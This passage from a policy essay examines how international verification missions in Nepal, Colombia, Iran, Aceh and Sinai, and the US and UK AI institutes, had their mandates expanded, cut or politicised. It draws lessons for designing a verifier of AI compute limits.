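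Politicians also blamed UNMIN for the deadlock over the fighters' future and for disorder outside the camps. Its leaders repeatedly and correctly explained that they had no power over either, but a visible foreign mission with a modest job was a convenient target for parties that didn't want to blame themselves. The Nepali case is evidence against the expectation that a narrow mandate will keep an AI verifier out of politics. UNMIN's count of soldiers became a scandal even though counting soldiers is about as technical as peace monitoring gets.

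UNMIN left in January 2011 with the fighters still in their camps. A committee of Nepal's own political parties took over the monitoring, and war didn't resume. Only about 1,400 of the 19,602 fighters eventually joined the national army, so the disputed count mattered much less than either side had expected.

### Tasks added and removed in Colombia

In Colombia, politicians changed the verifier's mandate openly, through votes in the UN Security Council. The 2016 peace agreement between the government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, ended a war that had lasted more than fifty years. The UN Verification Mission in Colombia has checked compliance with parts of the agreement since 2017.

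| Date | Resolution | Vote | Change in the mission's tasks | Who sought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2366 | Unanimous | Creates the mission, to verify former fighters' return to civilian life and security guarantees | The government and the FARC |
| May 2021 | 2574 | Unanimous | Adds compliance with the sentences of a special court | President Iván Duque |
| January 2023 | 2673 | Unanimous | Adds rural reform and the "ethnic chapter", which protects indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities | President Gustavo Petro's government and the former FARC |
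| August 2023 | 2694 | Unanimous | Adds a ceasefire with another guerrilla group, the ELN | Petro's government and the ELN |
| October 2025 | 2798 | 13 to 0, with the United States and Russia abstaining | Removes the court's sentences, the ethnic chapter and the ceasefire, which had lapsed | The United States |
| October 2026 | 2833 | Unanimous | Removes rural reform | President Abelardo de la Espriella's government |

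The Colombian government, not the mission's staff, sought the extra work. The Embassy of Colombia (2021) welcomed the added court task, describing it as Duque's request and part of the 2016 agreement. Duque was a conservative who had tried to change the law governing the same court. ABColombia's *The UK Government restates its commitment to support the full implementation* notes that the foreign minister stressed the "structural relevance" of both chapters in the letter requesting the 2023 additions. The United States voted for every expansion.

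The United States changed its position after Donald Trump returned to office and fell out with Petro, Colombia's first left-wing president, over drugs, immigration and Gaza. *Colombia* (2025), by Security Council Report, an organisation that tracks the Council's negotiations, describes how a right-wing Colombian hoping to run for president wrote to the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. The letter asked him to oppose the mission's renewal and accused the special court of letting former guerrillas escape justice. American diplomats then demanded that the mission's court, ethnic and rural tasks be removed. They called the court a source of impunity and argued that the ethnic chapter favoured one set of people over others, but apparently gave no specific reason for opposing the rural task.

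In mid-September 2025 the court announced its first "restorative" sentences, under which people who admit to grave crimes do work that repairs some of the harm. Their freedom is limited, but they do not go to prison. If the mission reported that a former commander was serving his sentence properly, that would help keep him out of prison and make the court look effective. Opponents of the court therefore had a good reason to remove the verifier before its first report on the sentences.

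Twelve of the Council's fifteen members formally objected to a draft that dropped the tasks covering the court and ethnic chapters, but Security Council Report found that the United States had let some of them know it was ready to veto the whole renewal. Petro's government also wanted the tasks kept, but it cared most about keeping the mission. So thirteen members voted for a mandate that most of them thought too narrow. Adding a task required the consent of all five permanent members, but because the mandate expired every October, any one of them could remove a task by threatening to block the renewal.

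After the vote, the American representative argued that UN missions often last too long, cost too much and try to do too much, and that this one had "expanded well beyond its original intended scope", according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2798 (2025) by Recorded Vote of 13 in Favour* (2025). The claim was true of the 2017 mandate but misleading about the court, since the peace agreement itself had envisaged outside verification of the court's sentences, as Slovenia's representative pointed out. Russia blamed the cut on a quarrel between the United States and Colombia and complained about the veto threat, although its own veto had ended the chemical weapons investigators' mandate in 2017. The United Nations' *Colombia Must Protect Former Combatants and Speed Rural Reform* reports that by January 2026 the mission had 200 fewer staff and 17% less money.

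De la Espriella's government then asked the UN Security Council to remove rural reform from the mission's mandate as well. The Council agreed unanimously on 30 October 2026 and renewed the rest of the mandate until 31 October 2027. Noticias Caracol's *Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU renueva su misión en Colombia* reports that the American representative praised Colombia for reducing the mission to its main function, while Panama's ambassador defended international verification of the land reform. The Colombian foreign ministry welcomed a return to the mission's "original focus". De la Espriella described the change as a matter of sovereignty, according to Minuto30's *La paz no puede ser sinónimo de impunidad* (2026).

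His argument has some force. The mission works in Colombia with Colombia's consent, land policy is normally a matter for an elected government, and outside verification has to end at some point. But rural reform was one of the state's promises to the FARC, and the government had now asked to be released from verification that it and the former guerrillas had requested together.

The removal also made a larger argument harder to settle. Colombia's ambassador to the UN, Mauricio Gaona, told the Council that the peace had been neither final nor stable nor lasting. Infobae's *ONU renovó hasta 2027 la Misión de Verificación en Colombia* (2026) gives his figures, including 29,004 members of illegal armed groups in 2026, up from 20,420 in 2016. Juan Manuel Santos, the president who signed the agreement, replied that the violence came from a failure to carry it out, as Infobae's *Juan Manuel Santos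 aseguró que Mauricio Gaona* (2026) reports. Judging between them would take impartial evidence of how much of the agreement the state had carried out, including the promised land reform. From November 2026, most of the evidence on land reform will come from the government itself.

### A finding and a war in Iran

The IAEA reports to a 35-country Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has complied. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, although most of the work that left them was about two decades old. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites nine days after that.

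Iranian officials blamed the agency for giving Israel a justification for the attack, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. The complaint is understandable given the timing, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said publicly during the bombing that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The Board had found that Iran broke its reporting duties, not that it was about to have a bomb. The vote probably made the attack easier to defend, mainly to people who hadn't checked what the Board decided.

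The agency became an easy target for Iran's parliament, which wanted to show defiance. On 25 June, a day after the ceasefire, parliament passed a bill to suspend cooperation with no votes against, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into force on 2 July. The law made inspections depend on the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and on approval from the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body. Iran had changed a verifier's access without its agreement. Grossi has replied that a state can't remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and put its duties aside because of a war.

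The suspension left basic questions open. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the Board's vote, but the attacks prevented inspectors from visiting it the next morning as planned. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency also estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb, and it hasn't been able to verify the stock since.

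In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the deal after UN sanctions returned. Inspectors had made about a dozen visits by November, none of them to the bombed plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Another war began on 28 February 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi told reporters in September 2026 that Tehran had said it would not cooperate with the agency until there was political progress. He promised not to put any inspector at risk but rejected the argument that danger made inspections impossible, pointing out that his teams were working near the front line in Ukraine.

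The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, the first such referral in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other site. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed gradual technical steps toward the inspectors' return. It also said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

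That sentence is easy to misuse. An agency that can't see the uranium would have to write it whether Iran had moved the material to a secret workshop or left it under rubble. Iran's enemies can present it as a sign of guilt, and Iranian politicians can present it as another reason to keep the inspectors out. Each side's use of the finding strengthens the other's, and no accurate wording would prevent this.

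### The American and British AI institutes

Politics changed the mission of the US AI Safety Institute, even though the findings of government AI testers rarely have serious consequences. President Joe Biden's administration created the institute in November 2023 under his executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its original aims as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and bringing companies and researchers together in a consortium.

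In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release and committed both sides to work together on evaluations and reducing risks. This made the institute something close to a verifier, although the companies had not promised to meet any standard it could check.

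By then the order behind the institute was an election issue. The National (2026) quotes the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal the order because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas". Trump revoked it in his first week back in office. The institute was not part of the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and it narrowly escaped deep cuts by the administration's cost-cutters. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that would have kept the word "safety", but five days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a name without it.

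| Date | Name | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Be industry's main contact in government, help to develop voluntary standards, and test American and foreign AI for threats to national security |
| May 2026 | The institute's consortium becomes the NIST AI Consortium | Work on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote US-developed AI |
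| Autumn 2026 | CAISSI, with "superintelligence" in the name in place of AI | No separate new mission announced with the name |

Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a break with the past. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the main job was largely unchanged. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate testing across the government. Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, defended the result in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a bipartisan continuation of the core mission.

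A team that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does much the same work under the centre's old and new names. But the 2025 mission added the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, and NIST (2025) described the aim of the centre's testing and research as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". An office meant to help an industry grow has a reason to be lenient when it finds a problem.

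The new mission also gave more attention to foreign AI, including possible backdoors for spies. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The tests may well have been sound, but a Chinese official could dismiss them by pointing to the centre's stated purpose. The official would have an even better excuse if CAISI were checking Chinese models under an agreement between the two countries.

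The consortium changed more than the centre did. In May 2026 NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists promoting American AI technology among the consortium's activities. Evaluation remained on the list, so its members would now both evaluate AI systems and help promote some of them.

In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. This latest renaming had nothing to do with testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he believed that AI's problem was its branding. NIST had retitled its general AI web page by 30 September, and Lee and Hedlin now call the centre CAISSI. The new name may cause some confusion because researchers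 use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, and an inspector could need to distinguish such systems from other AI.

The institute's funding has changed less than its name. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, and the centre's budget is now $15 million a year. So the administration that removed "safety" from the title kept funding the work, though the budget is tiny next to those of the companies it tests. Some in Congress want to give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June 2026 House Science Committee Republicans (2026) published a text that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST by statute. That would be worth another change of name, because a Commerce Secretary couldn't abolish or redirect a statutory centre with a press release.

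Britain's AI Safety Institute, which a Conservative government had launched in November 2023, also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the AI Security Institute under a Labour government in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit but left it with a clear job, and it kept the companies' cooperation and most of its staff.

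The British renaming also came three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government may have wanted a word that Washington would like better. If so, American party politics influenced the name of a British institute. It would still be a mild case, because the institute kept publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, including American ones, and neither of Britain's main parties campaigned against it.

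The difference between the two countries matters for proposals to give such bodies more power. Lee and Hedlin argue that an industry body or a government agency, rather than the companies themselves, should choose and pay the outside auditors of American AI companies. That would fix the main weakness of the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in the autumn of 2026. But an agency's choice of auditor would decide which companies faced trouble. The American centre has had three names and a new set of priorities in three years, even though its findings had almost no consequences during that time.

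## Safeguards that have kept monitors to their task

The United Nations missions in Nepal and Colombia stayed longer or took on more tasks than planned. By contrast, monitors in the Indonesian province of Aceh finished their main job in under four months and left after fifteen, and observers in Egypt's Sinai desert have done much the same work since 1982. The agreements behind the Aceh and Sinai missions tightly limited the verifier. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the rules for inspecting suspected chemical weapons sites did too, although nobody has used their procedures for the hardest cases.

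### Aceh's closed list of tasks

The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) fought for independence from Indonesia for almost thirty years. PBS (2005) put the death toll at about 15,000. In August 2005, GAM and the Indonesian government signed a memorandum of understanding in Helsinki. GAM would disarm, and Aceh would govern itself within Indonesia. The European Union and five Southeast Asian countries sent the Aceh Monitoring Mission to check that both sides kept their promises.

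The monitors could go anywhere in Aceh, and neither party could veto their operations, but their job was narrow. According to the summary of the memorandum published by the solidarity network APSN (2005), the mission would accept "only those tasks which are within the provisions of the MoU". The memorandum listed eight tasks, such as monitoring disarmament, the withdrawal of troops and changes to the law. It also required GAM to demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons.

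Disarmament took place in four stages. After the monitors verified each stage, Indonesia withdrew some of the soldiers and police it had sent from other provinces, so neither side had to give up everything before the other acted. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, part of a database on how parties carry out peace agreements, records that GAM handed over 1,011 weapons, of which only 840 counted. According to BICC, a German institute that studies conflict, Indonesia had withdrawn 25,890 soldiers and 5,791 police by the end of the year.

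The fixed number of weapons was probably the best safeguard in the memorandum. Nobody outside GAM knew how many weapons it had. If the memorandum had required GAM to hand over all of them, the monitors would have had to search for hidden guns, and Indonesia could have claimed for years that some were missing. With a fixed number, the mission could finish. However, GAM could meet the target and still keep some weapons.

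The figure of 3,000 fighters was less reliable. A World Bank survey in 2006 found that GAM had had substantially more. This caused trouble when money for former fighters had to cover more people than planned. But it harmed the monitors less than the disputed count did in Nepal, because the monitors in Aceh didn't have to certify each fighter.

The memorandum also let the head of the mission rule on alleged violations, and his rulings bound both parties. Disputes he couldn't resolve went to the chairman of the Crisis Management Initiative, the Finnish organisation that had mediated the talks. The chairman was Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland whom both sides had already accepted. The mission's staff included monitors from neighbouring countries, which made it easier for Indonesia to accept because it was wary of Western intervention after losing East Timor.

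The mission soon faced pressure to go beyond its closed list. A September 2005 report collected in Indoleft's *Helsinki & Cessation of Hostilities* describes calls for it to disarm Aceh's militias as well as GAM. The memorandum had made the Indonesian government responsible for illegal weapons held by other groups. Disarming the militias would have made many people safer, but it would also have set foreign monitors against groups that had not signed the memorandum.

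The mission began with a six-month term. Its organisers extended it three times, and for the last three months they limited its work to handling complaints and keeping in touch with the parties. It left on 15 December 2006, four days after a former GAM member won the election for governor, and Aceh has not gone back to war.

Human rights suffered most from the mission's narrow focus and early exit. The mission was tasked with monitoring human rights, but it took this to mean mainly new abuses connected with the agreement, rather than those committed during the war. *Reconfiguring politics* (Aguswandi and Large, 2008) includes a photograph of protesters outside the mission's office who said they were victims of abuses. The memorandum had also promised a human rights court and a truth commission, but the commission began work only in 2016, when the court had still not opened.

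The mission's defenders can argue that investigating old crimes would have turned the army against the agreement while troops were still leaving. This seems right for the autumn of 2005 but less convincing for 2006, when the soldiers had gone and the monitors were still there. A second mission with a separate mandate could have taken over the human rights work without endangering disarmament.

### Observers who report to Egypt and Israel

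Under their 1979 peace treaty, Israel returned Sinai to Egypt and both countries limited their forces near the border. The treaty divides the area into four zones. Egypt may keep up to 22,000 soldiers in the zone nearest the Suez Canal, up to 4,000 border troops in the next zone east, and only civilian police in the zone along the border. Israel may keep up to 4,000 soldiers in the fourth zone, a strip on its own side.

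Egypt and Israel wanted a UN force to monitor the military limits in their peace treaty, but the Security Council couldn't agree on one because the Soviet Union was opposed. In 1981 the two countries created their own, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO). Its published founding protocol gives it a short list of duties. The force runs checkpoints and patrols, verifies the limits at least twice a month, and checks again within 48 hours if either country asks.

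The Multinational Force and Observers in the Sinai reports each finding to the Egyptian and Israeli governments at the same time, within 24 hours. A confirmed violation "shall be rectified by the respective Party within 48 hours", but the protocol gives the force no power to punish a party that misses this deadline. Egyptian and Israeli liaison officers meet at least once a month to sort out problems, and either party or the force's commander can call a special meeting, to be held within a day.

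Egypt and Israel jointly control almost everything else. They appoint the Director-General for four years and may replace him early. They also approve the budget, the countries that supply troops and his choice of commander, who may not share his nationality. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Multinational Force and Observers (MFO)* describes the mandate as in effect a bilateral agreement, with Egypt, Israel and the United States paying for the mission.

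The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in the Sinai can leave only if both Egypt and Israel agree. This guards against a repeat of 1967, when a UN force left because Egypt told it to, and the two countries were at war within three weeks. The MFO's mandate also has no expiry date, so nobody can threaten to block its renewal, as the United States did with the mission in Colombia.

The limits on troops have proved more flexible than the verifier's job. The treaty lets the parties change their security arrangements "by mutual agreement", and they have often done so. In 2005 they let 750 Egyptian border guards deploy next to Gaza. After jihadist groups grew stronger in northern Sinai, Israel agreed to much larger Egyptian deployments, and in 2018 Egypt's army reported having about 42,000 soldiers in the peninsula, far more than the 26,000 the treaty allows there. The governments agreed on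 each exception and the observers checked compliance with the new limits, so the observers didn't have to decide whether fighting jihadists justified the extra troops.

This arrangement works less well when the governments disagree about what they agreed to. In May 2024 Israeli tanks took over the Gaza side of the border with Egypt, and Egypt protested that this broke the treaty. In January 2025 Israel's ambassador in Washington accused Egypt of building bases in Sinai that served only offensive purposes. In September 2025 Axios reported that Netanyahu had asked the Trump administration to press Egypt to reduce its forces there. Israeli officials claimed that Egypt had lengthened runways and dug underground stores that could hold missiles. Egypt replied that it had coordinated its deployments with Israel in advance.

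An outsider can't tell who was right, because under the protocol the force reports its findings to the two governments and no one is required to publish them. The public heard the accusation and the denial but not the force's count. Secrecy makes it easier for a government to correct a violation quietly, but it also lets politicians on either side exaggerate unchallenged. Still, neither government broke with the other. Israel approved a gas export deal with Egypt worth about $35 billion that December, and in August 2026 the MFO (2026) marked 45 years since the protocol and thanked the countries that supply its staff, money and equipment.

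The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) in Sinai depends heavily on the United States, which pays about a third of the cost and supplies hundreds of soldiers. In 2016 jihadist attacks led the MFO to move its headquarters from northern Sinai to the south, and in 2020 the American defence secretary considered withdrawing all American troops. Sharing the cost among three payers protects the force if one of them pays late, but the MFO could hardly replace the American contingent quickly.

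### An inspection that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. Negotiators feared that inspectors would use this right to spy and that governments would use it to harass each other, so they wrote unusually detailed limits on it.

To guard against harassment, the OPCW's Executive Council can vote to stop an inspection. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Council has 12 hours to do so if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and the accuser and the accused can't take part. If both sit on the Council, nine other members can keep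 the inspection going by abstaining.

Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty go ahead unless its Executive Council votes to stop them, whereas an on-site inspection under the test-ban treaty needs the approval of at least 30 of its council's 51 members. If each council were evenly split over a request, only the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence also requires council approval for challenge inspections, and the United States or China could avoid being inspected by staying silent.

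The safeguard against spying is managed access, which US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out step by step:

1. The host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team lands. No member of the team may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state.
2. Once the team reaches the edge of the site, it can watch and record the vehicles that leave.
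3. The host and the team negotiate which places the team may enter. The host has to start giving access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
4. As well as hiding papers and equipment, the host may limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present, so a sample doesn't reveal a company's product.
5. If the host withholds anything, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden item has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

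The inspection team "shall neither seek nor document information which is clearly not related" to the suspected violation, and may not keep irrelevant material it collects by accident. The proposal for whole-lab inspection of AI companies has no such rule.

Managed access can also hide a violation. One permitted technique limits inspectors to a set number of buildings, which they choose. If they may enter 10 out of 40 and have no idea where to look, they have a 25% chance of choosing the one with the secret laboratory. Intelligence about the site would improve their odds, but a government may not want to reveal how it got it.

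Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They also found that a host who was too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. But these trials, like those in seven other countries, used teams of only about ten people, and a large chemical plant could need many more inspectors.

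OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, so inspectors have never tried the procedure on a real suspect. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States, but none of these accusations led to a request. Tucker's workshop attributed this to governments' need to protect their intelligence sources and their fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

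Challenge inspections become harder to use the longer they go unused. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that every year without one raises expectations of the first. If the first team came back without clear evidence, the procedure might no longer deter anyone. Practical preparations have also lapsed. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies a team could use.

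SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that inspectors were thought to have overseen the end of Syria's declared chemical weapons programme by 2016, but that later investigations found repeated use of such weapons from 2014. Routine inspections of declared sites couldn't settle this. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people on 7 April 2018. No government requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW's existing Fact-Finding Mission went instead. It arrived in Damascus on 14 April and first visited an attack site seven days later. Challenge inspection rules would have required Syria to give access within four and a half days, though gunfire in the town could have delayed any team.

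OPCW members have also sent special missions to Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. These missions were easier to agree on than a challenge inspection, but their terms were more open to dispute. TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team* reports that in March 2026 Russia's envoy again demanded an end to the team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, complaining that its experts had not visited the scene of a 2016 attack. A safeguard that discourages governments from using one verifier may therefore push them toward others with weaker safeguards.

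The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged attacks but explained that the Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation. This rule has prevented the staff from expanding their own mandate, but it also leaves formal accusations to governments, which have been reluctant to make them for almost thirty years.

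### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment of uranium in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA could watch Iran's declared enrichment plants continuously, but the negotiators also needed a rule for undeclared sites, especially military ones. Iran feared espionage, while the other governments worried about delays. Inspectors had asked in 2012 to visit a building at Parchin, a military base near Tehran, and did not enter it until September 2015.

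The deal required that requests for access "not be aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". It also set a timetable:

1. The IAEA told Iran what worried it and asked for an explanation. This stage had no deadline.
2. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing and give its reasons. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern, and the two had 14 days to agree.
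3. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, "by consensus or by a vote of 5 or more of its 8 members".
4. Iran then had three days to comply.

The Commission's members were Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The five Western members could outvote the other three, and neither Russia nor China had a veto. If Iran still refused, it would have broken the deal, and any other member could start the process of restoring UN sanctions.

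Critics argued that 24 days was much too long. Netanyahu compared it to warning a drug dealer more than three weeks before a search. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, worried that Iran could clear away small-scale work in that time, such as tests of weapon parts that used no nuclear material. The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from sampling a workshop in Tehran for months while it renovated the building, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

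Moniz and Heinonen were both partly right. Moniz had good evidence about work with uranium, and any deadline was better than the three-and-a-half-year delay at Parchin. But Parchin also supports Heinonen's view, because Iran had demolished and rebuilt parts of the site by the time inspectors sampled it. The inspectors found only two particles of processed uranium, too few to show what had happened there.

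An AI verifier would have to set much shorter deadlines for some kinds of evidence. Moving 100,000 chips out of a data centre in 24 days would be difficult, and satellites might detect the trucks. But deleting the records of what the chips had computed could take minutes and leave no traces. If the Counting Office gained the right to check such records, country A would need to hand over fingerprints of them regularly, before any dispute.

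The 24-day timetable was never tested. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. The American withdrawal also left the Western members with four votes, one fewer than they needed. When the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in January 2020, it relied on Iran's ordinary inspection agreements rather than the 24-day procedure, and Iran didn't agree to the visits until August.

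The access rules kept the IAEA to its task under the Iran nuclear deal, and its inspectors did not search unrelated military bases. But rules about access cannot stop a government from leaving a deal, and the United States left while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

### Matching safeguards to kinds of drift

These agreements use different safeguards because they guard against different dangers. The table sorts the main ones by the kind of drift they address.

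| Safeguard | Drift it addresses | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of tasks | Expansion by the verifier's staff | Aceh: only tasks in the memorandum | Urgent problems outside the list go unchecked |
| Sunset clause | A mission that outlives its purpose | Aceh: six months, then three short extensions | Each renewal lets opponents demand cuts |
| Consent to changes | Expansion or contraction imposed by one side | Sinai: both parties agree to any change | One party can block a change that the agreement needs |
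| Separation of fact-finding from consequences | Political entanglement | Chemical weapons: inspectors report facts and the Council judges | A correct finding may change nothing |
| Rules on staff and funding | Capture by one government | Sinai: three main payers; chemical weapons: no inspectors from either side | Payers can still threaten to leave |
| Appeal body with a deadline | Contraction through refusal or delay | Iran: a vote within 24 days of a request for access | Whoever has the most votes decides |
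| Managed access | Collection of unrelated secrets | Chemical weapons: covered equipment and limited tests | A cheat may hide evidence in the same way |

Some of these safeguards conflict. A sunset clause prevents a verifier from staying on out of habit, but it also makes the verifier's mandate easier to shrink, as in Colombia. The Sinai force, by contrast, stays until both parties agree to end it, so neither can use a renewal deadline to pressure it, but it could continue for decades after it stopped being useful.

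A short mandate suits a job that can be finished, such as collecting 840 weapons. But checking a limit on AI training compute has no natural end, and a rival might plan to cheat in the month after inspections lapse. A and B gave the Counting Office five years. They would be safer if its mandate continued unless both voted to end it, with a fixed date for reviewing its methods.

Separating fact-finding from decisions about consequences also takes more than a sentence in a treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection team would report what it found and how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council would then decide whether the host had broken the Convention and whether the accuser had abused its right to request an inspection. It could also consider making the accuser pay part of the cost, which is a sensible way to discourage false accusations. The head of the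 Aceh mission, by contrast, both investigated complaints and ruled on them. He could do so because both parties wanted quick answers and the rulings concerned a short, clear document. A verifier who ruled on which AI research was dangerous would have far more freedom to create new rules.

An appeal body is hardest to design for two rivals. The Iran deal could rely on a vote because it had eight members with different interests. If two rivals each have one vote on a joint commission, every serious dispute will end in a tie, and the government that is refusing access will win. They could name a tie-breaker in advance whom both trust, as the Aceh peace agreement did with Martti Ahtisaari. They could also adapt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule and let an inspection go ahead unless both vote to stop it. The second option would be simpler, and it wouldn't depend on finding a person both sides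 trust.

None of the safeguards in the table stops the parties from jointly giving a verifier a worse mandate. A rule requiring consent protects Egypt and Israel from each other, but it doesn't protect a third country or the victims in Aceh who wanted a trial.

### Whether the rules worked or the cases were easy

Monitoring in Aceh and Sinai may have gone well because the parties already wanted peace. Governments that want an agreement to survive can write a short list of tasks and trust each other with the rest, while governments that expect cheating may demand a broad mandate. Narrow mandates would then look successful even if they made no difference.

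Suppose that willing parties keep 90% of their agreements and unwilling ones keep 20%, whatever the verifier does. If willing parties make 80% of the agreements with narrow mandates but only 30% of those with broad mandates, then 76% of the narrow-mandate agreements will succeed, compared with 41% of the broad-mandate ones. Although the mandate has no effect in this example, someone who compared the two groups would conclude that a narrow mandate nearly doubled the chance of success.

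Aceh's history gives some support to this explanation. The East-West Center, a research organisation in Honolulu, notes that two earlier agreements failed there. A truce in 2000 reduced the violence only briefly. A ceasefire signed in December 2002 brought in foreign monitors, but it collapsed in May 2003 when Indonesia declared a military emergency. According to an account that Tamilnation republished, the army undermined the ceasefire by encouraging demonstrations against the monitors.

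By 2005, GAM had lost many fighters in the army's offensive and dropped its demand for independence, and Indonesia had a new president who favoured talks. The tsunami of December 2004 had killed more than 100,000 people in Aceh and brought in foreign aid workers, which gave both sides more to lose from a return to war. These changes probably explain more of the success than the wording of the mandate. But the 2002 agreement had left the most important question, independence, unsettled, so its monitors were overseeing a truce between parties that still disagreed about it. The monitors in 2005 had a list of things that both sides had already agreed to do. A precise mandate may partly reflect the parties' willingness to settle and partly contribute to success.

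Comparative research suggests that outsiders help keep the peace. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tended to go to the civil wars where a ceasefire was hardest to maintain. After accounting for this, she found that their presence cut the risk of a new war by more than half. Her results are especially relevant to verifiers because small missions that relied on the parties' consent often did as well as larger ones with authority to use force. This is consistent with the experience of the Sinai force, which has never been able to compel Egypt or Israel to act.

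Her earlier article, *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), compared ceasefires between states, taking account of how likely each pair was to fight again. Peace lasted longer where the agreement included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees by outsiders or joint commissions for disputes. *Built-in Safeguards and the Implementation of Civil War Peace Accords* (2017), by Madhav Joshi, SungYong Lee and Roger Mac Ginty, found that parties carried out more of their promises when the agreement provided for verification, dispute settlement and temporary power-sharing.

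These studies support having a verifier and a way to handle disputes, but they don't compare closed lists of tasks with open ones, or short terms with long ones. They also measure whether peace lasted or the parties kept their promises, rather than whether the verifier kept to its mandate. The Aceh mission would score well on both. The IAEA's work under the Iran deal would score badly on the studies' measure because the agreement fell apart, even though the inspectors stayed within their terms.

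## What happens to monitors placed inside companies

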